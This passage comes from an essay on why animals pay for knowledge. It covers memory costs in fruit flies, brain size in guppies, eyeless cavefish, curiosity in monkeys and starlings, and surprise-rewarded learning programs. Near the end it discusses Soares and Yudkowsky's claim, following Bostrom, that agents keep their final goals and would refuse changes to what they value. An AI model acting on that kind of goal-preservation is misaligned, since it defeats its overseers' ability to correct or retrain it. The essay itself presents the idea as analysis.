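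If the animal has too few percepts, it should combine the states whose differences matter least. Dalla Riva's example is a bird of prey that sees movement in fine detail but distinguishes the textures of still objects poorly. In his simulations, the more important part of the world tended to receive more percepts, but the effect was small. He also proves that, under certain conditions on mutation, a large evolving population will approach the best available set of percepts.

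This result partly supports realism, because the theorem requires only that different states produce different percepts, regardless of which percept goes with which state. A creature could have a separate percept for each of a hundred amounts of water, in scrambled order, and still be ecologically veridical, though Hoffman could reasonably call such a set of percepts an interface.

The theorem is also about how well an animal can estimate the value of each state, whereas selection acts on what the animal does. A distinction between two states can improve an animal's estimates without improving any of its choices, as with the desert plant's faint weather cue. Selection may therefore maintain fewer distinctions than the theorem suggests.

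Even under the theorem's assumptions, selection doesn't favour a distinction that affects no task. An animal with more goals has a use for more knowledge, but it still has no reason to acquire knowledge that serves none of them. Dalla Riva also takes the number of percepts as given. He notes that each one needs nerve cells and energy, and leaves open how many an animal should have.

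## Flies bred to learn and fish bred for larger brains

Biologists have tried to measure the burden of extra nerve cells by breeding animals that learn better or have larger brains and checking what else changed. They call any resulting reduction in survival or reproduction a *cost*. A *constitutive* cost comes from having an ability, even if the animal never uses it, while an *operating* cost comes from using it.

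If all the costs of learning were constitutive, an animal that already had a good memory could fill it with useless facts and be no worse off. But any operating costs would make each useless fact it stored slightly harmful.

### Breeding flies with fruit and quinine

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred better learners from fruit flies collected in Basel. They offered the flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice, and added quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, to one of them. Some hours later they offered fresh jellies without quinine. A fly that had learned which fruit was bitter would still avoid it, so Mery and Kawecki raised the next generation from the eggs on the other fruit. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2004) explains in *When It Pays To Be Dumb* that they switched the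 bitter fruit in each generation so that the flies couldn't succeed just by evolving a dislike of one fruit. Other lines of flies lived in the same conditions without this selection.

Within 20 generations, the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer than the unselected ones, though they were no better at detecting quinine or telling the fruits apart. Zimmer asks why wild flies hadn't already evolved better learning if it evolves so easily. One possible answer is that its disadvantages would outweigh its benefits for them.

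To test this, Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, made larvae from the selected lines compete with ordinary larvae for yeast and counted how many became adults. They then did the same with larvae from the unselected lines. The larvae from the lines selected for learning were more likely to die. This happened in several separately bred populations, so an accident in one line is an unlikely explanation. The larvae did not have to remember which fruit was bitter, which suggests that the disadvantage was constitutive, meaning that it came with the ability to learn even when the ability was not used. However, fly larvae can learn too, so the selected ones may have been using their abilities while they fed.

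Flies bred for learning also had shorter adult lives. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred for long life had almost 40% less learning ability when young, although the difference disappeared as they aged. Since breeding for either trait reduced the other, some of the same genes probably affect both.

An experiment on parasitoid wasps, whose young develop inside other insects, found that fast learning had much smaller drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps bred for rapid learning with unselected ones and found no difference in lifespan, body fat, size, egg number or offspring. When selection stopped, the fast learners' descendants gradually lost their advantage, and they lost it more slowly when selection was only weakened. This suggests that the ability to learn fast had some drawback even when unused, which the other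 measurements missed. The lifespan test took place in comfortable conditions, so it could have missed a drawback that appears only when food is short.

### Twenty-four days of lessons

In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested whether flies also lose something by using their ability to learn. They took five selected lines, then in their 57th generation, and five unselected ones. They put 50 males and 50 females from each line in one cage and the same number in another.

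In one cage, the flies had a three-hour lesson every day for 24 days. The bitter fruit was pineapple one day and orange the next, so the flies had to keep replacing what they had learned. After each lesson, the flies had three hours to lay eggs on jellies without quinine, and Mery and Kawecki counted the eggs. The flies in the other cage had the same routine, but without quinine at any stage. All the flies spent the night with only plain agar and a little yeast, because a mild food shortage makes any harm from learning easier to detect.

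From about the twelfth day, the selected flies that had lessons laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with relatives that had none. The lessons made no difference to egg-laying in the unselected lines, which showed no detectable learning, so unpleasant food alone doesn't explain the decline. About 70% of the flies survived to the end of the experiment, with no detectable difference between the groups.

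Among flies that had no lessons, the selected and unselected flies laid similar numbers of eggs, so the ability to learn better did not by itself detectably reduce egg-laying. The decline in egg-laying with lessons varied a good deal among the five selected lines and was statistically clear in only two. In the last six days, the lines that still learned well had the largest declines, and no line kept both its learning and its egg-laying high. The correlation was −0.93, which is a rough estimate because there were only five lines.

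Mery and Kawecki offer three explanations. Learning may use energy and protein that would otherwise go into eggs. The selected flies may instead have become more sensitive to quinine, but they also learned better when the reward was sugar, and their ancestors had been exposed to quinine in every generation. Finally, old memories may have interfered with new ones. A fly that has learned to avoid both fruits might hold back its eggs even if it has plenty of energy. If so, the lines that laid the fewest eggs should also have learned worst, but the opposite happened. The energy explanation fits best, though the experiment didn't measure energy directly.

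### Two ways to store a lesson

The clearest evidence about individual memories comes from an experiment on how flies store them. Flies have two fairly durable kinds of memory: long-term memory, which requires the fly to make new proteins, and anaesthesia-resistant memory, which doesn't but fades sooner. A fly forms a long-term memory if it rests between lessons, and an anaesthesia-resistant one if it gets the same lessons without a break.

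Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies to associate a smell with a shock, then deprived them of food and water. Fagan (2005), on the research news site Alzforum, reports that flies that had formed long-term memories survived four hours less on average than the controls, a reduction of 19%, which implies that they lived about 17 hours instead of 21. Flies with anaesthesia-resistant memories lived as long as the controls.

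Both trained groups had learned that a certain smell accompanies a shock, so the difference in survival must come from how the flies stored that fact. The loss matters only if a fly goes long enough without water. A typical fly that found water after ten hours would live whether or not it had formed the long-term memory, but one that found it after 19 hours would live only if it had not formed the memory.

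Flies seem to avoid this danger by not forming long-term memories of shocks when they are starving. Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, trained flies that had gone without food for 21 hours, with rests between lessons. A drug that blocks protein production impaired memory in fed flies but not in starved ones. Mutants that can't form normal long-term memories also remembered as well as other flies when both groups were starved. The starved flies had evidently stored the lesson in the form that uses less energy. Feeding them sugar just before training restored their long-term memory.

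In a fed fly, two pairs of nerve cells that release dopamine become active in a slow rhythm during the rests. This rhythm allows long-term memories to form, and starvation suppresses it. Plaçais and Preat bred flies in which a minute of warmth switched on these cells and one other pair, so that starved flies formed the memories anyway. They then measured how long the flies survived without food or water.

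| Treatment of the starved flies | Long-term memory of the shock | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons, cells not switched on | no | normal |
| Cells switched on, no lessons | no | normal |
| Cells switched on, smells and shocks at separate times | no | no significant change |
| Lessons, cells switched on | yes | about 30% shorter |

The main comparison used 36 flies in each group. Neither switching on the cells alone nor experiencing the smells and shocks alone shortened the flies' lives, so the harm seems to come from forming the memory. Plaçais and Preat also cite an experiment that bred flies for different kinds of memory. Males from lines with better long-term memory and worse anaesthesia-resistant memory lived shorter lives than males from lines with the opposite pattern.

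Starving flies do form long-term memories of smells that accompany sugar. Plaçais and Preat suggest that this is because a fly usually eats when it learns where food is, and the meal provides far more energy than the memory uses. They cite evidence that sweet food without calories produces only short-term memories. A memory of danger might be just as useful later, but the fly doesn't get food when it forms one.

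Other work shows that hunger doesn't simply switch off long-term memory. National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die* (2013) describes experiments by Yukinori Hirano in which fasts shorter than 16 hours improved long-term memory and longer ones shut it down. *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory* (2022) found that starved flies trained repeatedly without rests can still remember a shock the next day. Their nerve cells sustain this memory by burning ketone bodies, a fuel supplied by neighbouring support cells. *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply* (2024) found that the kind of food memory a fly forms also depends on how long it has starved. Mutants that can't make octopamine, a chemical messenger, formed long-term memories after a fast that produced only less stable ones in normal flies. So normal flies may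 be suppressing a kind of memory they are able to form.

Long-term memory may also replace anaesthesia-resistant memory, which takes less energy to form. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* (2025), a review, describes mutant flies that can't form long-term memories and remember less the more lessons they receive with rests in between. Presumably the training erases their anaesthesia-resistant memory, and no long-term memory replaces it. If so, a normal fly that forms a long-term memory loses its anaesthesia-resistant memory as well as using energy.

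### Guppies with larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred fish directly for brain size. They couldn't weigh a guppy's brain while the fish was alive, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents and weighing their brains. They then bred from the offspring of pairs whose brains were unusually large or small for their body length. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that they began with three groups of 75 pairs and produced a large-brained and a small-brained line from each. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size.

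The large-brained females did better in a learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts. *Being Smart Comes at a Price*, a short account of the experiment, adds that they had fewer offspring, although each was as large as the offspring of small-brained parents. These results agree with the *expensive-tissue hypothesis* of the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler, who proposed that humans could supply a large brain with energy partly because our gut, which also uses a lot of energy, is small. In later tests on the guppies, the large-brained fish were no more eager to eat and no better at digesting food, and the females grew more slowly for their first ten weeks.

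The biologists Healy and Rowe argued that the first experiment had not shown that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the claim in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) supported it with a second test, reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, in which large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males.

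But a larger brain didn't help with every task. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020) tested 96 females from the seventh generation on serial reversal learning, in which an animal learns which choice brings food and the experimenter then repeatedly swaps the right and wrong choices. Brain size didn't predict how the fish approached this task. Similar brains don't explain this result, since by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of nerve cells.

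Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that fish bred for larger brains also had more proactive personalities, meaning that they were bolder and quicker to explore. A bold fish might do better in a maze partly because it hesitates less, so the maze result may not be due to better learning alone.

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from a test with predators. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015) found that larger brains helped females survive but made no difference to males. Large-brained males also have more pronounced sexual traits, which can attract predators as well as females, and this may have cancelled the benefit.

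For females, then, a larger brain can improve survival while reducing the number of young. In a made-up example, small-brained females average three broods of ten young each, while large-brained females have only nine young per brood. The large-brained females must live long enough to average 3.33 broods to produce as many young. The same brain could therefore be an advantage in a stream full of predators and a disadvantage in a safe aquarium.

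### Eyes in the dark

The Mexican tetra is a small fish whose river populations have good eyes and many of whose cave populations have none. Eyes use energy but provide no useful information in complete darkness, so biologists can use this species to study an organ that has become useless. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, measured how much oxygen the eyes and the visual part of the brain use in sighted fish. They calculated that vision accounts for 15% of the energy a one-gram fish uses at rest, but 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain make up a smaller share of a larger body.

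For a young fish, this is a large saving. If a sighted one-gram fish could live on its reserves for 85 days at rest, an otherwise identical fish without a visual system could live on them for 100. Cavefish save even more energy by having no daily rhythm in their metabolism. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican cavefish save energy by eliminating the circadian rhythm in metabolism*, found that surface fish use more energy during what would be daytime, even in constant darkness. Cavefish lack this daily increase, and so use 27% less energy than surface fish when each lives in its natural light conditions.

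Knowing how much energy eyes use doesn't tell us why the fish lost them. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* points out that few studies have checked whether the caves are short of food. Charles Breder, who watched these fish in their caves, doubted that food was short, although conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived. If energy was plentiful, the eyes could have decayed because mutations that damaged them no longer did any harm. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* suggests they could instead have shrunk as a side effect of selection for other senses.

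Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, found that young cavefish catch prey better in the dark than young surface fish do. But when they crossed the two forms, offspring with smaller eyes were no better at it than the others, so the loss of eyes did not cause the cavefish's better hunting.

A different group of cavefish offers only weak evidence against the energy explanation. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* examines fish that sense their surroundings with an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. The cave-dwelling fish produce stronger fields on average than their surface relatives, so the paper infers that they have enough food and probably didn't lose their eyes to save energy. But an animal can use a lot of energy on a useful sense and still benefit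 from losing a useless one.

### Animals that lose or shrink their brains

Some animals use a brain for only part of their lives. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) describes *Sacculina*, a parasitic barnacle that lives in crabs. Its free-swimming larva develops a small brain, which it uses to find a suitable crab and a good place to attach. A female then injects a mass of cells into the crab and abandons the rest of her body, including the brain. From then on she is little more than a network of roots with reproductive organs. Her distant ancestors kept their brains as adults.

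Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that digests part of its brain, but Nautilus reports that it then grows a new and larger one. The brains of some shrews, stoats and moles shrink by up to 25% each autumn and grow back in spring. In winter the animals think less well but need less food.

Koalas have smaller and smoother brains than their close relatives, and Nautilus links this to their diet of poisonous leaves with few nutrients. But nobody has formally tested their cognition, and a small, smooth brain isn't a reliable sign of low intelligence. These cases fit the idea that animals lose nerve tissue when its benefits no longer justify the energy it uses, but they don't measure how much energy the tissue used or what else changed along with it. The shrews are the most persuasive case because the same animal's brain grows again when food returns.

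### When better learning helps

Better cognition also often goes with greater success. Nautilus mentions birds whose larger brains help them survive in cities, fish that learn fast and breed more successfully, and mouse lemurs whose results in cognitive tests predict their survival. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition* reports faster growth in grasshoppers that learned better. Such evidence can't always separate cause from effect, because good health may improve both learning and survival.

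Breeding experiments offer a better test. Male fruit flies normally fight off rivals and court several females. Zimmer (2014) describes an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki paired each male with one female for dozens of generations. The males became worse at learning, which suggests that competition for mates normally favors males that learn well, and that learning ability declines when selection for it stops, as it did in the wasps.

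Good learning can also be harmful for reasons unrelated to energy. Psychologists at the University of Exeter tested how quickly pheasant chicks could reverse an association they had learned. Nautilus reports that the quickest chicks were less likely to survive. The birds lived in managed countryside, where feeders provided food in predictable places. The researchers suspect that flexible birds tried other places, covered more ground and met more predators. The same flexibility might have helped them survive if the feeders had often run empty.

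### Knowledge, tissue or linked genes?

When better learning comes with harm to an animal, the harm could come from growing and running nerve tissue, or from a gene that improves learning and separately damages something else, rather than from knowledge itself. Biologists call such multiple effects of one gene *pleiotropy*. If an animal needs more tissue to learn more, selection can reduce the harm only by making the tissue more efficient. But if the harm is an unrelated side effect of a gene, another mutation might remove it and leave the learning intact.

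The experiments on fly memory are the best evidence that acquiring knowledge can harm an animal. In the 2005 test, the groups differed in their training, so linked genes are unlikely to explain why one group died four hours sooner. Plaçais and Preat's flies lived as long as the controls when they weren't trained, so the genes for the heat switch didn't shorten their lives on their own. Each memory used something that a starving fly needed. A fly would presumably need just as much protein to remember a smell it will never meet again as one it will meet tomorrow. A useless memory is therefore a disadvantage, because it uses resources and, like the desert plant's useless cue, brings nothing in return.

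The tetra's eyes are almost the opposite case. In a dark cave, they use energy to maintain their tissue but give the fish no visual knowledge. Much of the energy a brain uses whether or not the animal is learning may likewise go to keeping cells alive, regardless of what they store.

The results from guppies and long-lived flies are harder to interpret. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* linked the guppies' brain size to the activity of a single gene, better known for helping blood vessels grow. Such a gene could affect the gut or the ovaries directly, even if the brain took no energy from them. Selection for brain size also changed the guppies' personalities and sexual traits, which would be surprising if it had altered only the energy available to the rest of the body. The flies' shorter lives could likewise result from genes that affect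 both learning and lifespan, rather than from the energy learning uses.

Extra food would help to distinguish these explanations, because it should reduce harm caused by a lack of energy but might not reduce harm caused by a gene's side effect. Mery and Kawecki's results weakly support the energy explanation. Their selected lines differed little in learning or egg-laying when food was plentiful, and the trade-off between the two appeared only after days of lessons on a poor diet.

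### From the laboratory to the wild

The speed of these changes shows that ordinary populations already contain genes for better learning and larger brains. According to Zimmer (2008), the flies became better learners in only 15 generations. If those genes were always beneficial, natural selection should have made them nearly universal, so Mery and Kawecki take the remaining variation as a sign that learning has disadvantages. But variation could also persist because better learning helps in some years or places and harms in others, as the pheasants suggest.

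Laboratory selection may exaggerate a trait's drawbacks. The experimenter chooses parents for a single trait, so a gene that improves it can spread even if it does considerable harm in other ways. Over thousands of generations in the wild, selection could favour genes that give the same benefit with less harm. But regular meals in the laboratory can also mask drawbacks, as they may have done with the wasps. Even when a breeding experiment clearly shows a drawback, it is therefore a poor measure of how large that drawback would be in nature.

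Results from one species may not apply to another. The reported costs of learning vary between animals, and *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases* lists slower development in mites, fewer offspring in butterflies and worse foraging in bumblebees. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* (2013), Aiello herself warned against extending the guppy result to other animals and asked for similar work on mammals such as mice. Wilcox notes in *Expensive Organs* that comparisons among primates don't support a trade-off between gut and brain, although the idea seemed most important for that group.

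Wild fish from Panama show how easily people can mistake one kind of ability for general intelligence when they interpret a test. Zimmer describes small relatives of the guppy that live above and below waterfalls in the same streams. The fish above have few predators, while those below have several and compete more for food. Researchers from the University of Edinburgh took fish from both parts of four streams and timed them in mazes with food at the end. The fish from above the falls solved the mazes twice as fast.

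The fish that lived among predators also explored more of the maze, so they were not necessarily less intelligent. The researchers think that a fish with few enemies can concentrate on the best place to feed, while a fish with many needs to know where predators are and where it can hide. Exploring a dead end in the maze did not help the fish find food, but exploring a similar place in a stream might have helped them find a refuge.

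## Curiosity: why animals and people pay for information they cannot use

Monkeys, birds and people sometimes give up food or water, or risk pain, for *non-instrumental information*, which can't change any outcome they will get. We might expect them to ignore it, since exploring takes time and energy, and storing what they learn takes more. Under Good's theorem, a rational agent has no reason to sacrifice anything for it. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025) cites experiments in which humans and a range of mammals and birds preferred such information, sometimes even when getting it required a considerable sacrifice.

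### Monkeys that pay with water

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey got a large or a small drink of water, with equal chances whichever target it chose. But one colour produced a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while the other produced a meaningless one. Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

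A monkey that knows a large drink is coming might prepare its mouth and enjoy the water more. To test this, the researchers changed the task so that an informative symbol always appeared well before the water. The monkeys could choose only whether to learn the size of the drink at once or after a delay, and they still preferred to learn at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match, so they weren't just choosing a colour they liked.

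The researchers also recorded 47 nerve cells that probably release dopamine, which helps the brain learn what brings rewards. The cells that became more active when a monkey could expect more water also became more active when it could expect information. This suggests how a monkey could weigh information against water, though these monkeys never had to, because both colours brought the same amount of water.

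Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) found in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* that monkeys reliably gave up water to learn the result of a gamble early. According to a University of Rochester news release, the monkeys would accept up to 25% less water. In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) describes another experiment, in which rhesus monkeys gave up more juice the more uncertain the result was, and the most when the odds were close to even.

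### Starlings that choose less food

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered starlings a much worse trade. Pecking one key gave a bird a 20% chance of food, and a colour immediately showed whether the food was coming. Pecking the other gave it a 50% chance, but the colour that appeared did not show whether food was coming. Either way, the bird had to wait ten seconds for the result, even if it already knew there would be no food.

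A bird that always chose the informative key would get 60% less food than one that always chose the other. After some practice, the six birds chose the informative key 99.9% of the time. The researchers then gradually lowered that key's chance of giving food while keeping the other key's chance at 50%.

| Chance of food from the informative key | Share of choices for that key | Food lost |
|---|---|---|
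| 20% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 15% | almost all | 70% |
| 10% | almost all | 80% |
| 5% | about 75% | 67.5% |

Only when the informative key never brought food did the birds clearly prefer the other one.

The birds understood what the colours meant. When they could choose between the colours directly, they took the one for certain food over an uncertain one more than 80% of the time, and the one for no food over an uncertain one less than 6% of the time. In a second experiment, one group got the information only at the end of the ten-second wait, and these birds almost never chose the informative key. So the starlings would give up food to learn the result early, but not to learn it just before it happened.

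### People, pens and magic tricks

Nagel describes a comparable experiment with people, by the psychologists Hsee and Ruan. Each participant spent four minutes in a room with 30 pens they could click, supposedly waiting for another study to start. Clicking a pen with a red sticker always gave a mildly painful shock, and clicking one with a green sticker never did. A yellow sticker meant that the pen might give a shock. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. The uncertainty itself seems to have attracted them, since they could have clicked the green pens to relieve boredom without risk, or the red ones if they wanted a shock.

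In another study Nagel discusses, people risked an electric shock to learn the answer to a trivia question or the secret of a magic trick. Hungry people took similar risks for a snack. The same reward areas of the brain were active during both kinds of decision, and people took greater risks when they reported more curiosity or hunger.

### A rule that works in the wild

Vasconcelos and colleagues think their starlings followed a rule that helps birds find food in nature. When a predator sees that its prey is certain to escape, it gives up the chase and looks for something else, so the bad news saves it time. The predator's ancestors would rarely have had to wait after learning that no food was coming, so it may ignore such waits when it judges how good an option is.

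A starling that did this would count only the successful waits on the informative key, and would rate that key at one meal per ten seconds. The other key brings one meal per 20 seconds of waiting. The informative key therefore looks twice as good, and its rating stays the same when its chance of food falls from 20% to 10%. This matches what the birds did and explains why they lost interest in information that came late, since a bird that learns the outcome only at the end has to count every wait.

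But the rule isn't always the best one even for a bird that can leave. The trials were 25 seconds apart. If a bird could leave as soon as it got bad news, but then needed 25 seconds to find its next opportunity, the informative key would bring it 0.2 meals every 27 seconds on average. The other key would bring 0.5 meals every 35 seconds, or nearly twice as much food over the same time. The informative key would be better only if the next opportunity came within about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by arguing, from theories of learning, that animals comparing two options also ignore the time between opportunities. The usefulness of information in nature therefore explains only part of the preference, and the rest depends on this second shortcut.

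If this account is right, animals should seek early news most in situations where their ancestors could have acted on it, whether or not they can use it in the laboratory.

### A by-product of liking rewards

The animals may be drawn to the symbols rather than the information. A symbol that always comes before a large drink becomes attractive in its own right, and a monkey will choose the target that sometimes produces it if that attraction outweighs the disappointment of the symbol for a small drink. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that their experiment can't rule this out. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* offers a related explanation, based on the pleasure of looking forward to a reward and how surprise changes it. An animal that gets good news early can look forward to its reward for longer, which would also explain why the starlings didn't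 care for late information.

On this view, animals should want news about rewards, especially good news, and have little interest in anything else. One group of starlings provides some evidence against the simplest version of this view. For these birds, the informative key showed a colour when no food was coming and went dark when food was certain, so good news never came with a bright signal. The birds preferred the other key at first, but after a few sessions they chose the informative one about 98% of the time. However, they may have learned to like the dark key.

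### Wanting to know

A third explanation is that animals value knowledge for itself. If so, they should give up more for information when there is more to learn, welcome bad news as well as good, and investigate things that have nothing to do with food. The monkeys gave up the most juice when the odds were even, which seems to fit this explanation but could also result from the pleasure of anticipation. Suppose good news has probability *p* and pleases an animal in proportion to how unexpected it is, or 1 − *p*. The average pleasure is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when the odds are even.

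Behaviour that involves no food is better evidence. Nagel describes rhesus monkeys that learned to undo six catches and levers in the right order, although they could see from the start that the device contained no food. Octopuses explored plastic toys equally often whether they were full or hungry, but were more likely to explore food when hungry. Many of the people who clicked yellow pens must have known that they might get a shock.

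Monkeys' curiosity may still be narrower than ours. Haseltine and Beran (2024), in *For the Sake of Curiosity*, found that people playing a gambling game looked up what they would have won by choosing differently, but capuchin monkeys didn't. An animal with a general wish to know would presumably want this information too. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026), people who decided to look up these outcomes had more activity in two parts of the brain's reward system, including the region where Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded their monkeys' dopamine cells. But knowing what you missed can help you choose better next time, so this information isn't entirely useless.

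The first and third explanations are compatible. Information may have helped an animal's ancestors survive, and selection may therefore have made learning enjoyable, just as it made sugar taste good. The by-product explanation conflicts with both, because it implies that selection never favoured seeking information as such. It may well be right about some of the experiments with food and water, but it doesn't easily explain the octopuses.

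### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

The computer scientists Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto used simulations to show how selection could favour a drive for something other than fitness itself. They gave otherwise identical reinforcement-learning agents different built-in rewards, let each agent learn for a lifetime, and then ranked the agents by a separate measure of fitness.

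In one of their simulations, an agent moved around a small grid containing two boxes, and its fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the boxes held no food until halfway through the agent's life. The most successful agents were rewarded for opening boxes as well as for eating, even though only eating counted towards fitness. They practised opening the boxes while they were empty, so they could eat as soon as food appeared.

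A made-up example shows when such a reward is worth having. Suppose a creature lives for 100 days, and the boxes contain one meal a day from day 51. A creature that enjoys only eating has no reason to practise before then, so it starts learning to open a box on day 51, takes 20 days and gets 30 meals. A creature that enjoys opening boxes already knows how by day 51 and gets all 50 meals, but it uses a tenth of a meal's worth of energy on each of the first 50 days, which leaves it with 45. If the boxes stay empty for its whole life, it loses ten meals' worth of energy. On average, its curiosity is an advantage if the boxes fill up in more than 40% of lifetimes.

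In the other lifetimes, opening boxes would look like a waste of energy, but it has option value, like the desert plant's temperature cue. The simulation results also depend on the agents' limits, since an agent that knew food was coming and could plan for it would practise without any reward for opening boxes.

### Curiosity as an appetite for surprise

Nagel cites this work to support her account, in which curiosity speeds up learning by making knowledge a direct goal. She points out that an agent can learn a great deal without being curious. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess with only a reward for winning and a penalty for losing, became better than any human. A chess game lasts about 40 moves a side, so the program always got feedback quickly.

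Food and mates are much rarer in nature than results are in chess. Rewards are also rare in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to explore a labyrinth of 99 rooms and random moves reach the first reward only about once in 500,000 attempts. An average person scores about 4,700 points. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, had scored no points after a million rounds of training, whereas programs rewarded for surprise as well as for points did well. This is good evidence that curiosity helps when rewards are rare, at least for programs that learn by trial and error.

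Animals may benefit in a similar way. In one experiment, researchers chased rats around an arena with a noisy remote-controlled car. Only rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels to explore found the hidden way out within three minutes. Exploring had not brought them food, but it seems to have prepared them for danger. But the rats from plain cages had also missed out on exercise and stimulation, so knowledge may not have been the only difference.

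The philosopher Peter Carruthers once objected that a bee can't want knowledge, because it has no concept of knowledge. Nagel answers by comparing curiosity with thirst. Thirst keeps the body supplied with water, but the brain detects only the concentration of certain ions. In the same way, she says, a curious animal's brain detects surprise, which usually means that the animal is learning something. The animal can seek surprises without thinking about its own mind.

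This explains why curious animals don't stare at the random flicker of an untuned television. The flicker is full of information in Shannon's sense, but a viewer who has no expectations about the next dot can't be surprised by it. People are also most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer, and so have an expectation that could easily be wrong.

But surprise does not always bring knowledge, as Nagel acknowledges, since an illusion can surprise an animal and leave it with a false belief. Similarly, if programs rewarded for surprise find a button that changes a television's channel at random, they may keep pressing it and stop exploring. So it may be more accurate to say that the animal wants surprise and that the purpose of that drive is knowledge. In the terms used earlier for ice crystals and worms, knowledge would be a revealed goal and surprise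 an internal one.

### Could an agent calculate instead?

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an agent could get all the benefits of curiosity without enjoying discovery, by estimating the value of each piece of information and investigating whenever the estimate was high enough. An earlier post by Soares, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes between the behaviour that helps us learn, the evolved drive that causes it in humans, and the value we place on curiosity for its own sake. An effective agent needs the behaviour, but not necessarily the other two.

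Nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't foresee, a difficulty that also applies to the paperclip maximiser's research. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds treasure. But they point out that our own curiosity is already selective. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes us very curious and discoloured ground slightly curious, but we don't wonder each morning whether our hands are still attached. A calculating agent could study past cases in which idle investigation turned out to be useful, and work out how often to investigate each kind of oddity without knowing what it will find.

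This answers the objection in principle, but the agent needs a lot of data. Suppose it takes a minute to dig up an odd patch, and one patch in 1,000 hides something that saves 2,000 minutes of looking for food. On average, digging saves two minutes for every minute spent. Yet an animal that dug up 1,000 patches would have a 37% chance of finding nothing, and might sensibly give up. If 1,000 of its ancestors had each dug up 100 patches, they would have made about 100 finds in total. Selection can respond to that benefit, so an inborn drive can contain information that no single animal could collect for itself.

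A machine may be able to collect knowledge by reading about centuries of human discoveries, many of which people made because they were curious. A commenter on Soares's post adds that machines able to copy one another's experience may need very little curiosity. A kitten has to play to learn to hunt because its mother can't copy her skills into its brain, but a robot cat could start with everything earlier robot cats had learned.

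Calculation also takes time. If looking under a stone takes one second and deciding whether to look takes two, an animal should just look. Soares and Yudkowsky's agent can avoid most of this calculation by adopting general policies, such as always investigating squawks but digging up odd patches only when that is easy. It would then behave much like a curious animal. The main difference is that it would drop a policy that was no longer useful, whereas the starlings kept choosing the informative key for thousands of trials.

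Another commenter asks how a machine would become intelligent enough to do any of this. Curiosity helps a learner improve before it can plan well, so developers may build it in or training may produce it. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* supports this objection. Soares and Yudkowsky allow that some machines may acquire such drives, but expect the drives to differ from human curiosity. They also think a machine with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

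This last claim may not apply to every machine, because they also argue, like Bostrom, that agents keep their final goals. If so, a machine that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to become one that valued it only when useful. It would replace its curiosity only if it saw it as a tool or a nuisance. Their argument is therefore convincing about machines that never valued discovery, but it doesn't show that machines trained to be curious will stop being curious.

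### Pure mathematics

Pure mathematicians often study questions with no known use, and their theorems sometimes become useful long afterwards. A theorem about remainders that Leonhard Euler published in 1763 became part of an encryption method in the 1970s. But such later benefits can't explain how people came to enjoy these problems. Natural selection spreads a trait when the people who have it leave more descendants, and encryption helps people whether or not their ancestors liked number theory.

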